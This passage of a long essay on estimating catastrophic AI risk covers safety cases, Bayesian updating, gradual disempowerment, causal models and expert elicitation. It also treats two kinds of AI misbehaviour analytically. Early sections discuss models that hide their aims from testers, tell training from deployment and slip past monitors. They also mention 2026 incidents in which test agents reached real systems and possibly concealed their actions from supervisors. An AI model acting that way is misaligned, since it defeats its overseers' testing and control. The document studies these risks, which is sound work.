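Carlsmith's premises are about systems that might exist by 2070. A developer about to release a model faces the narrower question of whether that model could do serious harm by pursuing aims nobody gave it. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

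In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to Carlsmith, a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances determine whether it is safe in practice. A developer making a safety case about misalignment can draw on these three factors, arguing that tests have found no lasting harmful aims, that the model couldn't carry out a harmful plan, or that monitoring and limited access would stop such a plan.

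Each line of argument has a weakness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists, among its preconditions for danger, that a system knows it is an AI and can tell training from deployment. Good test results from such a system would be less reassuring. Arguments that a model lacks the ability to cause harm stop holding as models improve. Monitoring works only if the developer has closed off the routes that a model would use.

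The three lines are also unlikely to fail independently, because a model that can hide its aims from testers may also be better at planning and avoiding monitors. A long list of safeguards, like a long list of stages, can therefore make a risk look smaller than it is.

Touzet and colleagues note that safety cases don't aim to estimate how likely or how severe a harm is. The terms "low" and "very low" don't specify either. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1% and another 0.01%. If Anthropic meant the same thing by each term in both months, its change from "very low" in July to "low" in September shows that it thought the risk had risen, but not whether it had risen by 10% or tenfold.

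A rating for one model also doesn't give the risk from the whole industry. Suppose developers release 20 leading models in a year and each independently carries a 0.5% chance of disaster. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

At 0.01% per model, it would be 0.2%. A developer could describe either per-model figure as "very low". It could be more precise by publishing, for instance, a range for the probability that a given model, by pursuing unintended aims, causes at least 50 deaths within a year of release.

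### What the 2026 incidents change

In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments, including in the case OpenAI described in August. These incidents can't provide a base rate for the loss of human control, because the frequency of small incidents doesn't show how often catastrophes happen. They are evidence about individual premises in the argument for misalignment risk, especially how hard it is to keep capable systems within their limits.

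By Bayes' rule, how far an incident should move an estimate depends on how surprising it would be if misalignment were easy to prevent. Suppose two assessors, Maria and Jonas, both start at Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 and think at least one such incident would be 90% likely if the premise is true. Maria thinks it would be 60% likely even if the premise is false, because testers make mistakes when setting up test environments and an agent told to get through obstacles may not recognise where the exercise ends. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5. Jonas had trusted safety training to prevent such incidents and would have said 20%, so his ratio is 4.5.

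| | Maria | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 before the incident | 40% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Premise 3 after the incident | 50% | 75% |
| Carlsmith's overall 5.1% becomes | 6.4% | 9.6% |

Both reasoned correctly from what they expected. Someone who was already sure that such incidents would occur whether or not alignment is hard should hardly change their estimate of the risk. This may be why some of the most and least worried people react so little to them.

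The agent's goal also matters. If it was pursuing the assigned task in a way nobody had authorised, the incident is evidence that developers struggle to set limits, but weaker evidence that models form lasting goals of their own. If it hid its actions from its supervisors, the incident is stronger evidence of risk, because it weakens safety arguments that rely on test results and monitoring. Investigators can sometimes use logs to distinguish these cases, so an assessor should expect to revise her likelihood ratio when a detailed account comes out.

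Incidents can also lower an estimate. Carlsmith's hopes for premises 4 and 5 depend on people learning from warning shots, and he cites the way nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Soares expects people not to learn. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning shot, and predicted that governments would not even ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous. He also thinks few AI failures would be large enough to frighten everyone and still small enough to survive. An assessor who agrees with Carlsmith might lower the probability of premise 5 if developers and governments respond to the 2026 incidents with lasting controls, while one who agrees with Soares would first want to see those controls hold up against commercial pressure.

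If Maria treated three such incidents as independent, her probability for premise 3 would rise from 40% to 69%. But if all three happened because testers made the same mistake in setting up their environments, she should stay close to 50%.

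## Estimating systemic risk

A systemic harm usually has no date, culprit or log to investigate, whereas a test agent's break-in to a real system has a date, a culprit and often a log. For example, the share of US output paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). Suppose it falls to 50% by 2036. No single day would mark the harm, because each year's drop would be small enough to look like noise. AI would be one cause among several, along with trade, weaker unions and the market power of large firms. Its contribution would also depend on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. AI would be responsible for 7 of the 10 percentage points if the share would have fallen to 57% anyway, but for 12 points if other trends would have raised it to 62%.

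As with ransomware, this comparison gets harder to make as AI spreads, because researchers cannot withhold AI from half the world's economies the way they can from half the participants in a trial.

### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or permanent decline. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

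Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The risk of collapse depends on how fragile a society is as well as on how likely the trigger is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening in a decade, and that it would cause a collapse one time in 1,000 in a resilient society but one time in 20 in a society weakened by slow damage. The risk of collapse over the decade is then 0.01% in the first society and 0.5% in the second. An assessor who classifies the disaster only as malicious use would overlook the slow damage that made it fifty times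 as likely.

Critics of the accumulative account point out that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but because the world recovered, it is little evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Grey and Segerie cite a 2020 analysis to support the view that a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. An assessor should therefore estimate the chance of recovery separately from the chance of collapse.

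Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it directs attention to thresholds and early warning signs. But she leaves the thresholds and the models of feedback to future work, so her account helps an assessor decide what to monitor but does not provide a probability. She criticises the decisive account as too simple, because its standard example, a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips, leaves out most of how AI interacts with complex societies.

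### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over society without any trigger and without an AI system that seeks power. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also pursue profit or state power more effectively where these already conflict with what people want. Companies that gain economic power can use it to change laws and public opinion, so a loss of influence in one area spreads to others. People may eventually be unable to command enough resources even to survive.

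They compare this future with today's "rentier states", whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Sharing out the profits to remedy this could make the problem worse, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might grow richer while their influence shrinks. Crime could fall and public services improve. An assessor looking only for the growing instability of Kasirzadeh's scenario would miss the loss of influence.

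*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. It expresses human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter is partly a value judgement. Even with an agreed scale, an assessor could measure only present influence and would have to forecast whether people could ever regain what they had lost.

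Kulveit and colleagues quote one personal estimate, from the researcher Andrew Critch. He sees a 50% chance that, once human-level AI exists, humanity will gradually cede control to it in a way that leads to extinction. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His estimate doesn't cover futures in which people survive without influence, and it is weak evidence because it rests on one researcher's judgement.

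Even if AI replaces most human work, not everyone may lose power. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, power should pass to shareholders or rulers. That would be a different grave harm, and it would require partly different safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to oversee. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution despite its head start. The example shows that owning the old sources of wealth does not guarantee lasting power, but in that case other people gained the power.

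### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have repeatedly resisted disruptive technologies. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the EU and China, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

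This history supports both sides. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but think AI-equipped security forces could detect and stop protests early. Who is right may depend on timing, because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that countries that hold back from adopting AI could fall behind, so that the states where people have the least influence end up with the most powerful economies.

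An assessor persuaded by Jedlička should lower her probability of a permanent, worldwide loss of influence and raise her probability of violent conflict over AI. He thinks such conflict could begin before the most advanced systems exist, because people act on what they expect.

### What indicators can measure

Assessors can look in statistics for early signs of these changes. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each area of society, and the table lists some of them, along with one way each could mislead.

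| Area | Proposed indicators | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP; share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending without supervision | A manager who approves every AI recommendation still counts as the decision-maker |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by people; depth of relationships with AI | A human author may take the main ideas from a chatbot |
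| Politics | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security forces | Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI |

Such figures give the direction and speed of a change, but not the probability of a catastrophe. To estimate that probability, an assessor would also need to know how much influence people can lose before the loss becomes irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

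People might lose some of their influence while they still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real use of language models, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work drifts away from human values, human influence declines even if no jobs are lost. Labour's share of GDP could stay the same throughout, so an assessor would also need evidence from people's conversations with AI assistants.

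### A forecast about democracy

To make the vague harm of democratic decline countable, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in LEAP's ninth wave how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian by 2040. The index already classes China and Russia as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada.

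Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay about the same. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian, bringing the total to four or more, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more.

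"About the same" is a central forecast, and someone who expects two authoritarian states may still see some chance of four, so these answers don't mean that rapid progress raises the risk from zero to 25%. For example, a forecaster might think rapid progress is 30% likely and give four or more authoritarian states a 25% chance in that case and 5% otherwise. Her overall probability, weighted across the two cases, would be 11%, and her central forecast could still be two. Rapid progress would add 20 percentage points to her estimate compared with slower progress. We can't calculate this difference for the panel because the published figures don't include a probability of four or more without rapid progress.

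The question can be settled, but the answer covers only part of the harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that still holds elections while its politicians rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, write those laws and even explain what the law is. Its citizens would have lost much of their influence, yet the country might keep its rating. A democracy could also deteriorate badly without being classified as authoritarian. The count gives India the same weight as Canada, leaves out every democracy outside the ten largest economies, and would include a coup unrelated to AI. A second question, such as what share of new national laws AI will have drafted by 2040, would cover some of what the first leaves out.

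### Models with feedback

To estimate what a policy would change, an assessor needs a model of what causes what. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one sequence for a gradual loss of control, in which more capable AI leads to wider use, which displaces workers, who then can't afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues, however, argue that effects also act on their causes, as when AI companies use their wealth to weaken regulation and weaker regulation makes them wealthier.

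A Bayesian network, a common tool for causal risk models, can't directly represent such a loop. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. The probability of any overall state is the product

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

As Jackson and colleagues note, a standard network must not contain cycles. An invented example shows what goes wrong if it does. Wealth is either concentrated or spread out, and regulation is either weak or strong. Suppose concentrated wealth is 80% likely if regulation is weak and 30% likely if it is strong, and weak regulation is 80% likely if wealth is concentrated and 30% likely if it is not. Multiplying these gives:

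| | Weak regulation | Strong regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated wealth | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% |
| Wealth spread out | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |

The four cells cover every possibility, but they add up to 125%.

Modellers can get round this by dating each variable, so that wealth in one year affects regulation in the next, which affects wealth in the year after. If the probability of concentrated wealth starts at 30%, it rises to 52.5% after one round and 58% after two, and settles at 60%. Dating the variables makes the model much larger, and there are no data for most of the probabilities it needs. Even at a single date, a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024.

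Differential equations handle feedback more compactly. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use two of them to model how people lose skills when they delegate work to AI. H is human skill, D is the share of work people delegate and K is AI's capability, each between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people gain skill by practising the work they still do, at a rate set by α, and lose it by delegating, at a rate set by β. The constant ε, set to 0.01, allows them to relearn even when they have no skill left. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate too (δ).

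In Park and colleagues' simulations, human skill stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability (K) is below 0.80. Skill drops to 0.59 when K reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90, so a small improvement in AI causes a large loss of human skill. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill than in the baseline simulation.

The evidence for the threshold itself is weaker. The paper measures K by dividing AI's scores on four tests by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold of 0.85, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025. Either a collapse of skills is still under way or test scores are a poor measure of K. For its largest data set, school mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, the paper uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, so these results can't confirm a threshold for AI.

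The model also allows a faster recovery than they suggest. They put the timescale for relearning from almost no skill at about 1/(αε), or 100/α. But if people stop delegating entirely, the first equation gives a time from zero to half of full skill of

t = ln(102) / (1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α

If α is 0.1 a year, that is about 46 years instead of 1,000. Losing a skill for two generations would be serious but not permanent.

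### Dividing a harm among its causes

Even with a perfect causal model, assessors could not determine how much of a disaster is "systemic". According to Grey and Segerie, races between developers make every kind of AI risk more likely. In the MIT study, experts rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, but much of the damage would come through accidents, misuse or misaligned systems, which assessors also count under other categories.

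Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misalignment disaster has a 2% chance if developers race and a 0.5% chance if they don't, and that a race is 80% likely. The total risk is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.7%

Ending the race would cut the risk from 1.7% to 0.5%, a reduction of 71%. Solving alignment would cut it to zero, a reduction of 100%. The two reductions add up to 171% because 1.2 percentage points of the risk require both a race and a misaligned system, so removing either one eliminates that part of the risk.

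An assessor can make the shares add up to 100%, for example by using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each measure removes over every order in which the measures could be introduced. Ending the race removes 1.2 points if it comes first and nothing if alignment is already solved, which averages 0.6. Solving alignment removes 1.7 points if it comes first and 0.5 if the race has already ended, which averages 1.1. The averages sum to the 1.7 points that both measures remove together, but the 0.6 doesn't predict what a government would achieve by ending the race tomorrow, which would remove 1.2 points.

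There is therefore no unique answer to how much of the risk is systemic, but there is one to how much risk a given measure would remove, provided the assessor specifies which other measures are in place. Her figures must also reflect causal effects, not just correlations. If reckless companies are both more likely to race and more likely to build unsafe systems, a treaty against racing would not make them less reckless, and the risk would stay above 0.5%.

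With the same invented figures, a funder could compare a treaty that lowers the chance of a race from 80% to 50% with research that halves the risk of disaster whether or not there is a race:

| Measure | Risk left | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1.25% | 0.45 points |
| Research | 0.85% | 0.85 points |
| Both | 0.625% | 1.075 points |

Together the two measures remove less than 1.3 points, the sum of their separate effects. The treaty might still be better value if it cost less than about half as much as the research, or if slower competition also gave developers time to build safeguards against misuse. To find out, the funder would have to estimate how much the treaty would reduce each kind of risk and add up the reductions, counting any disaster with several causes only once.

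## Eliciting and combining expert judgements

The ransomware model, Carlsmith's premises and the choice between a treaty and research all depend on numbers that nobody can look up. An assessor who emails a few colleagues and averages their replies won't know whether they understood the question in the same way or copied one another. Other industries collect expert estimates more carefully. For example, *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a US study of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

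### Running an elicitation

To estimate whether attackers with AI help will cause a deadly blackout in an EU country by the end of 2031, an assessor first needs a panel. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues ran thought that useful estimates require people who know both the field and how AI is developing, and that such people are rare. The usual substitute is a mixed panel of grid engineers, security researchers and AI specialists. Superforecasters can bring experience in estimating probabilities, but the workshop did not settle whether they can judge how much an AI system helps with one technical step of an attack.

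The choice of panel can greatly affect risk estimates. In an early study led by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, two panels of security experts estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop working malware. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, according to Lorenz and Fritz.

Next, everyone gets the same evidence and the same precisely worded question. This is meant to reduce availability bias, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. A panel that meets a week after a famous hack will probably overestimate the risk of hacking unless the briefing also covers the many attacks that failed. But a briefing can also cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number seen, so a baseline figure in it will pull estimates towards that figure. The ransomware experts needed a baseline because they were estimating what AI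 would add to it. One of them still gave a value three times lower, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert ignored the baseline.

The experts then write down their estimates and reasons in private. If the most senior engineer spoke first, the others would anchor on her number, and junior colleagues might defer to her even if they knew more about the software. Written reasons also reveal misunderstandings, such as an expert counting blackouts that would have happened without AI.

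Each expert should give a range as well as a best guess, because people are often overconfident. Murray and colleagues looked for signs of overconfidence by checking whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert, only 0.08 for another, and 0.38 on average. An expert who gives an outlying guess with a narrow range may know something the others don't, but should be able to explain what it is.

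After that, the panel discusses the reasons, and everyone estimates again in private. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz calculated that one measure of the spread in the human experts' estimates fell by about a quarter between rounds. The experts may have learned from one another or merely given in to the majority. The assessor can find out by asking everyone who changed an answer which argument persuaded them.

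The last step is to combine the experts' answers. The assessor should choose the rule for combining them before she sees them, or she may be tempted to pick the one that gives the result she expected.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Three established procedures carry out these steps differently:

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous, through a facilitator's summaries | Open discussion between two private rounds | None required |
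| What each expert gives | An estimate with reasons, in every round | Lowest and highest plausible values, best guess, and confidence in the range | A median and a 90% range, including for test questions |
| Usual combination | Mean or median of the last round | Equal weights | Weights based on the test questions |
| Bias it mainly targets | Deference | Overconfidence | Overconfidence |

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer questions over several rounds, and between rounds they see only a facilitator's summary of the group's arguments. Nobody knows who holds which view, so a junior engineer can contradict a famous one without repercussions, but experts also can't question the person who made an argument. A study with three rounds usually takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour.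 The MIT study of 24 AI risks used this method.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Murray and colleagues used it for the ransomware scenario, with superforecasters leading the discussion. IDEA lets experts question one another directly, which clears up misunderstandings faster than written summaries do, but it also gives confident speakers more influence.

Experts asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. IDEA's four-part question instead lets them choose a range first and then say how confident they are that it contains the true value. Suppose an expert thinks there are between 4 and 25 gangs, most likely 10, and is 60% confident in that range. To compare it with other experts' 90% ranges, an analyst can multiply the distance from 10 to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 1 to 32.5. This adjustment is crude, and Murray and colleagues instead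 fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers.

Both methods normally give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, and the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives a value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 95% chance of falling below. Her weight is then

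weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information

An expert's information score is higher when her ranges are narrower, and her statistical accuracy score measures her calibration. With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect one answer below her range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. If the actual counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, her accuracy score is 0.62, because a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly 62% of the time by chance. If they are 5, 5, 5 and 5, half the answers are outside her ranges and the score is about 0.00014. Narrower ranges can hardly make up for an accuracy score more than 4,000 times lower, and analysts often give such experts no weight at all, so one or two people may determine most of the result.

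### Whether weighting helps, and what to test

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from other fields that had used his method. They calculated the weights from some of the test questions and scored the combined judgements on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were statistically more accurate on the held-back questions. In 2008 Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in a smaller set of studies. The evidence favours performance weighting, but less strongly than 26 out of 33 suggests, and Cooke was judging his own method.

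Weighting experts by performance may also make little difference to the combined estimate. Lorenz and Fritz describe a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the median was around 120 millimetres when the specialists were weighted equally, and the published median, which weighted them by performance, was close to that.

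Weather forecasters similarly weight computer models by skill, and Jackson and colleagues report that this gives sharper and better calibrated forecasts than weighting the models equally. Forecasters can check their models against new observations every day, but a panel on AI catastrophes may never have an outcome to check its judgements against.

Good test questions for AI are hard to find. They must concern the same subject as the real question, and specialists in that subject must not already know the answers. Developers publish test scores quickly, so a specialist may remember last month's result. For the blackout panel, an assessor could use unpublished figures on break-ins at grid operators, or a new model's score on a hacking test before its release. Those questions would show who understands network security and current AI, but not who can judge whether a hostile group will want to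 kill people, or how an AI system much more capable than today's will behave.

Weighting experts by their performance on test questions makes sense for quantities similar to those in the questions, such as the cost of recovering from an attack. For the probability of a catastrophe, equal weights are easier to defend until someone shows that skill on the test questions carries over to estimating it.

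### Five answers and three ways to combine them

Suppose five experts put the probability of some AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 50) / 5 ≈ 15.2%

and the median is 5%. The third common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The five probabilities correspond to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. Multiplying these odds and taking the fifth root gives

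(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 1/1)^(1/5) ≈ 1/23.7

which is a probability of about 4.0%. Using odds avoids an inconsistency in the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves. That would give 3.5% for the catastrophe and 82.2% for no catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%.

If a regulator has to act on any risk above 10%, the choice of rule decides whether it acts. The rules also react differently when one expert becomes more extreme:

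| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Highest answer is 90% instead of 50% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Lowest answer is 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the experts has the right theory of AI and each is equally likely to be that person. There is then one chance in five that the probability is 50%, one in five that it is 20%, and so on, which averages to 15.2%. Murray and colleagues make this assumption by drawing one expert at random for each run of their simulation. The two most worried experts contribute 14 of the 15.2 percentage points, so the assessor should check that they understood the question and deserve equal weight.

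Using the median requires no such theory. Extreme answers don't move it, so it suits a large survey in which some people misread the question or tick a box at random. But a panel that answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 5% and 5% would also have a median of 5%, although its most worried members are far less worried.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have seen much the same evidence and whose errors are about as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them. It treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as equal to a move from 5% to about 35%. An advantage is that if every expert triples her odds after an incident, the combined odds triple too, so a combined probability of 4.0% becomes 11.2%. Its weakness is that one extremely confident sceptic can lower the result a lot, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero.

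None of these rules works when experts each hold separate evidence. Suppose five investigators all start at 10%, and each finds an independent clue that lowers her estimate to 5%. Every rule above gives 5%, but someone who knew all five clues would estimate about 0.3%. Specialists in AI risk mostly read the same papers and test results, so an assessor should rarely choose a combined estimate outside the range of the panel's answers.

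For a decision about a severe AI risk, the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities is usually the best starting point, because experts such as Carlsmith's reviewers disagree about how AI works and nobody has shown which of them is right. A report on what experts think should give the median. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable choice for a few practised forecasters who have shared their evidence, unless any of them has given a probability near zero without a strong argument.

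Whichever rule the assessor uses to combine the answers, she should publish all of them, without names if necessary. A mean of 15.2% could come from five experts who all said 15.2%, in which case more discussion would probably change little. It could also come from the five answers above, and then it would be worth finding out what the expert at 50% and the expert at 0.1% disagree about. Publishing every answer also lets readers apply a different rule.

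Experts' ranges also need to be combined carefully. If one expert expects 1 to 10 gangs and another expects 100 to 1,000, averaging the ends gives a range of about 50 to 505, which excludes every value the first expert thought plausible. Assigning half the probability to each range preserves the disagreement.

### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to ask language models instead. Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and had each one estimate a quantity and give reasons. Another instance of the model then summarised the answers, and the personas revised them.

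Lorenz and Fritz first tested the approach, using a single round, on numbers they could check. They hid one AI system's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and had the personas estimate it from other systems' results. With the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the tasks. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When they removed the names of the systems and the tasks, most of the accuracy disappeared, so the models were using knowledge about the systems rather than just patterns in the figures. The personas' uncertainty ranges were less reliable and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

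Lorenz and Fritz then compared models with people on questions that have no known answer. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, much less than the two human panels differed from each other. In the ransomware scenario, the models' medians were close to the humans' for probabilities but not for counts, such as the number of gangs. Murray and colleagues had found the same split with simulated experts, but theirs gave lower quantities than the humans, while Claude Opus 4.1 expected a larger increase than the humans did if attackers had very capable AI. An assessor therefore can't correct the error with a fixed adjustment. Fritz also took part in the ransomware study, so the two comparisons are not fully independent.

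The models also diverged from people on the distant future. In the ice-sheet study, the two models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median, and their medians for 2300 differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

A panel of five personas is less informative than a panel of five experts. In the first round of the ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After seeing the summary, the personas differed by only 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. An analyst who took the personas' final agreement as a sign of certainty would be badly overconfident. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the differences between models.

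Simulated experts can also give inconsistent estimates. In the study by Murray and colleagues, they sometimes estimated less harm from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions specified that it could also solve all the easier ones.

Language models are already useful for testing a questionnaire before people see it. The ransomware briefing listed both the share of victims who pay and the average payment. The question asked only how much victims pay when they do pay, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures to get a starting estimate. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Models can also repeat an elicitation when new evidence arrives. Adding recent observations to the ice-sheet briefing lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%, without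 the need to reconvene the specialists.

### Asking AI models about AI catastrophe

The most ambitious use of such estimates so far is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), an online dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced in September. It takes the unweighted median of forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) page, the system runs every week, and each model searches the web, chooses its own sources and gives a short rationale.

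On 10 September the models' median probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, with AI as the proximate cause, was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. These figures imply that the annual risk grows, from 0.01% in the first twelve months to an average of about 0.14% a year from then until the end of 2030.

For 2050, the four individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median was 6%, which implies a mean of 5.25% if the median was calculated in the usual way, as the midpoint of the middle two. Using the mean instead of the median would therefore make little difference here.

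The models are more worried than the human experts in LEAP, the Institute's panel, who answered similar questions in May and June:

| | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, LEAP experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves 2.5% for other causes by 2050 in AIRO and 2.2% in LEAP. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but the models' estimates seem to differ from the experts' mainly on AI.

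The case for trusting AIRO relies on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. Its questions come from prediction markets and from datasets such as economic series. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that models can't have memorised the answers, because they make their forecasts before the events happen. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which no model had done before.

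"Indistinguishable" means only that the test did not detect a difference. The Institute also extrapolates from forecasts that the superforecasters made in 2024, and it admits that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and that they rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute's caveats support part of the objection. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the best human forecasters were still slightly ahead and that AI would catch up in about six months.

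A more serious problem for AIRO is that models can see the market's price when they answer a market question. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with market prices and found none that clearly beat them after allowing for the number of comparisons. The median superforecaster and one of Cassi's systems came close. Models may therefore do well on these questions by doing little more than staying near a price that is already good, and they would have no comparable price to use when forecasting the death of a tenth of humanity.

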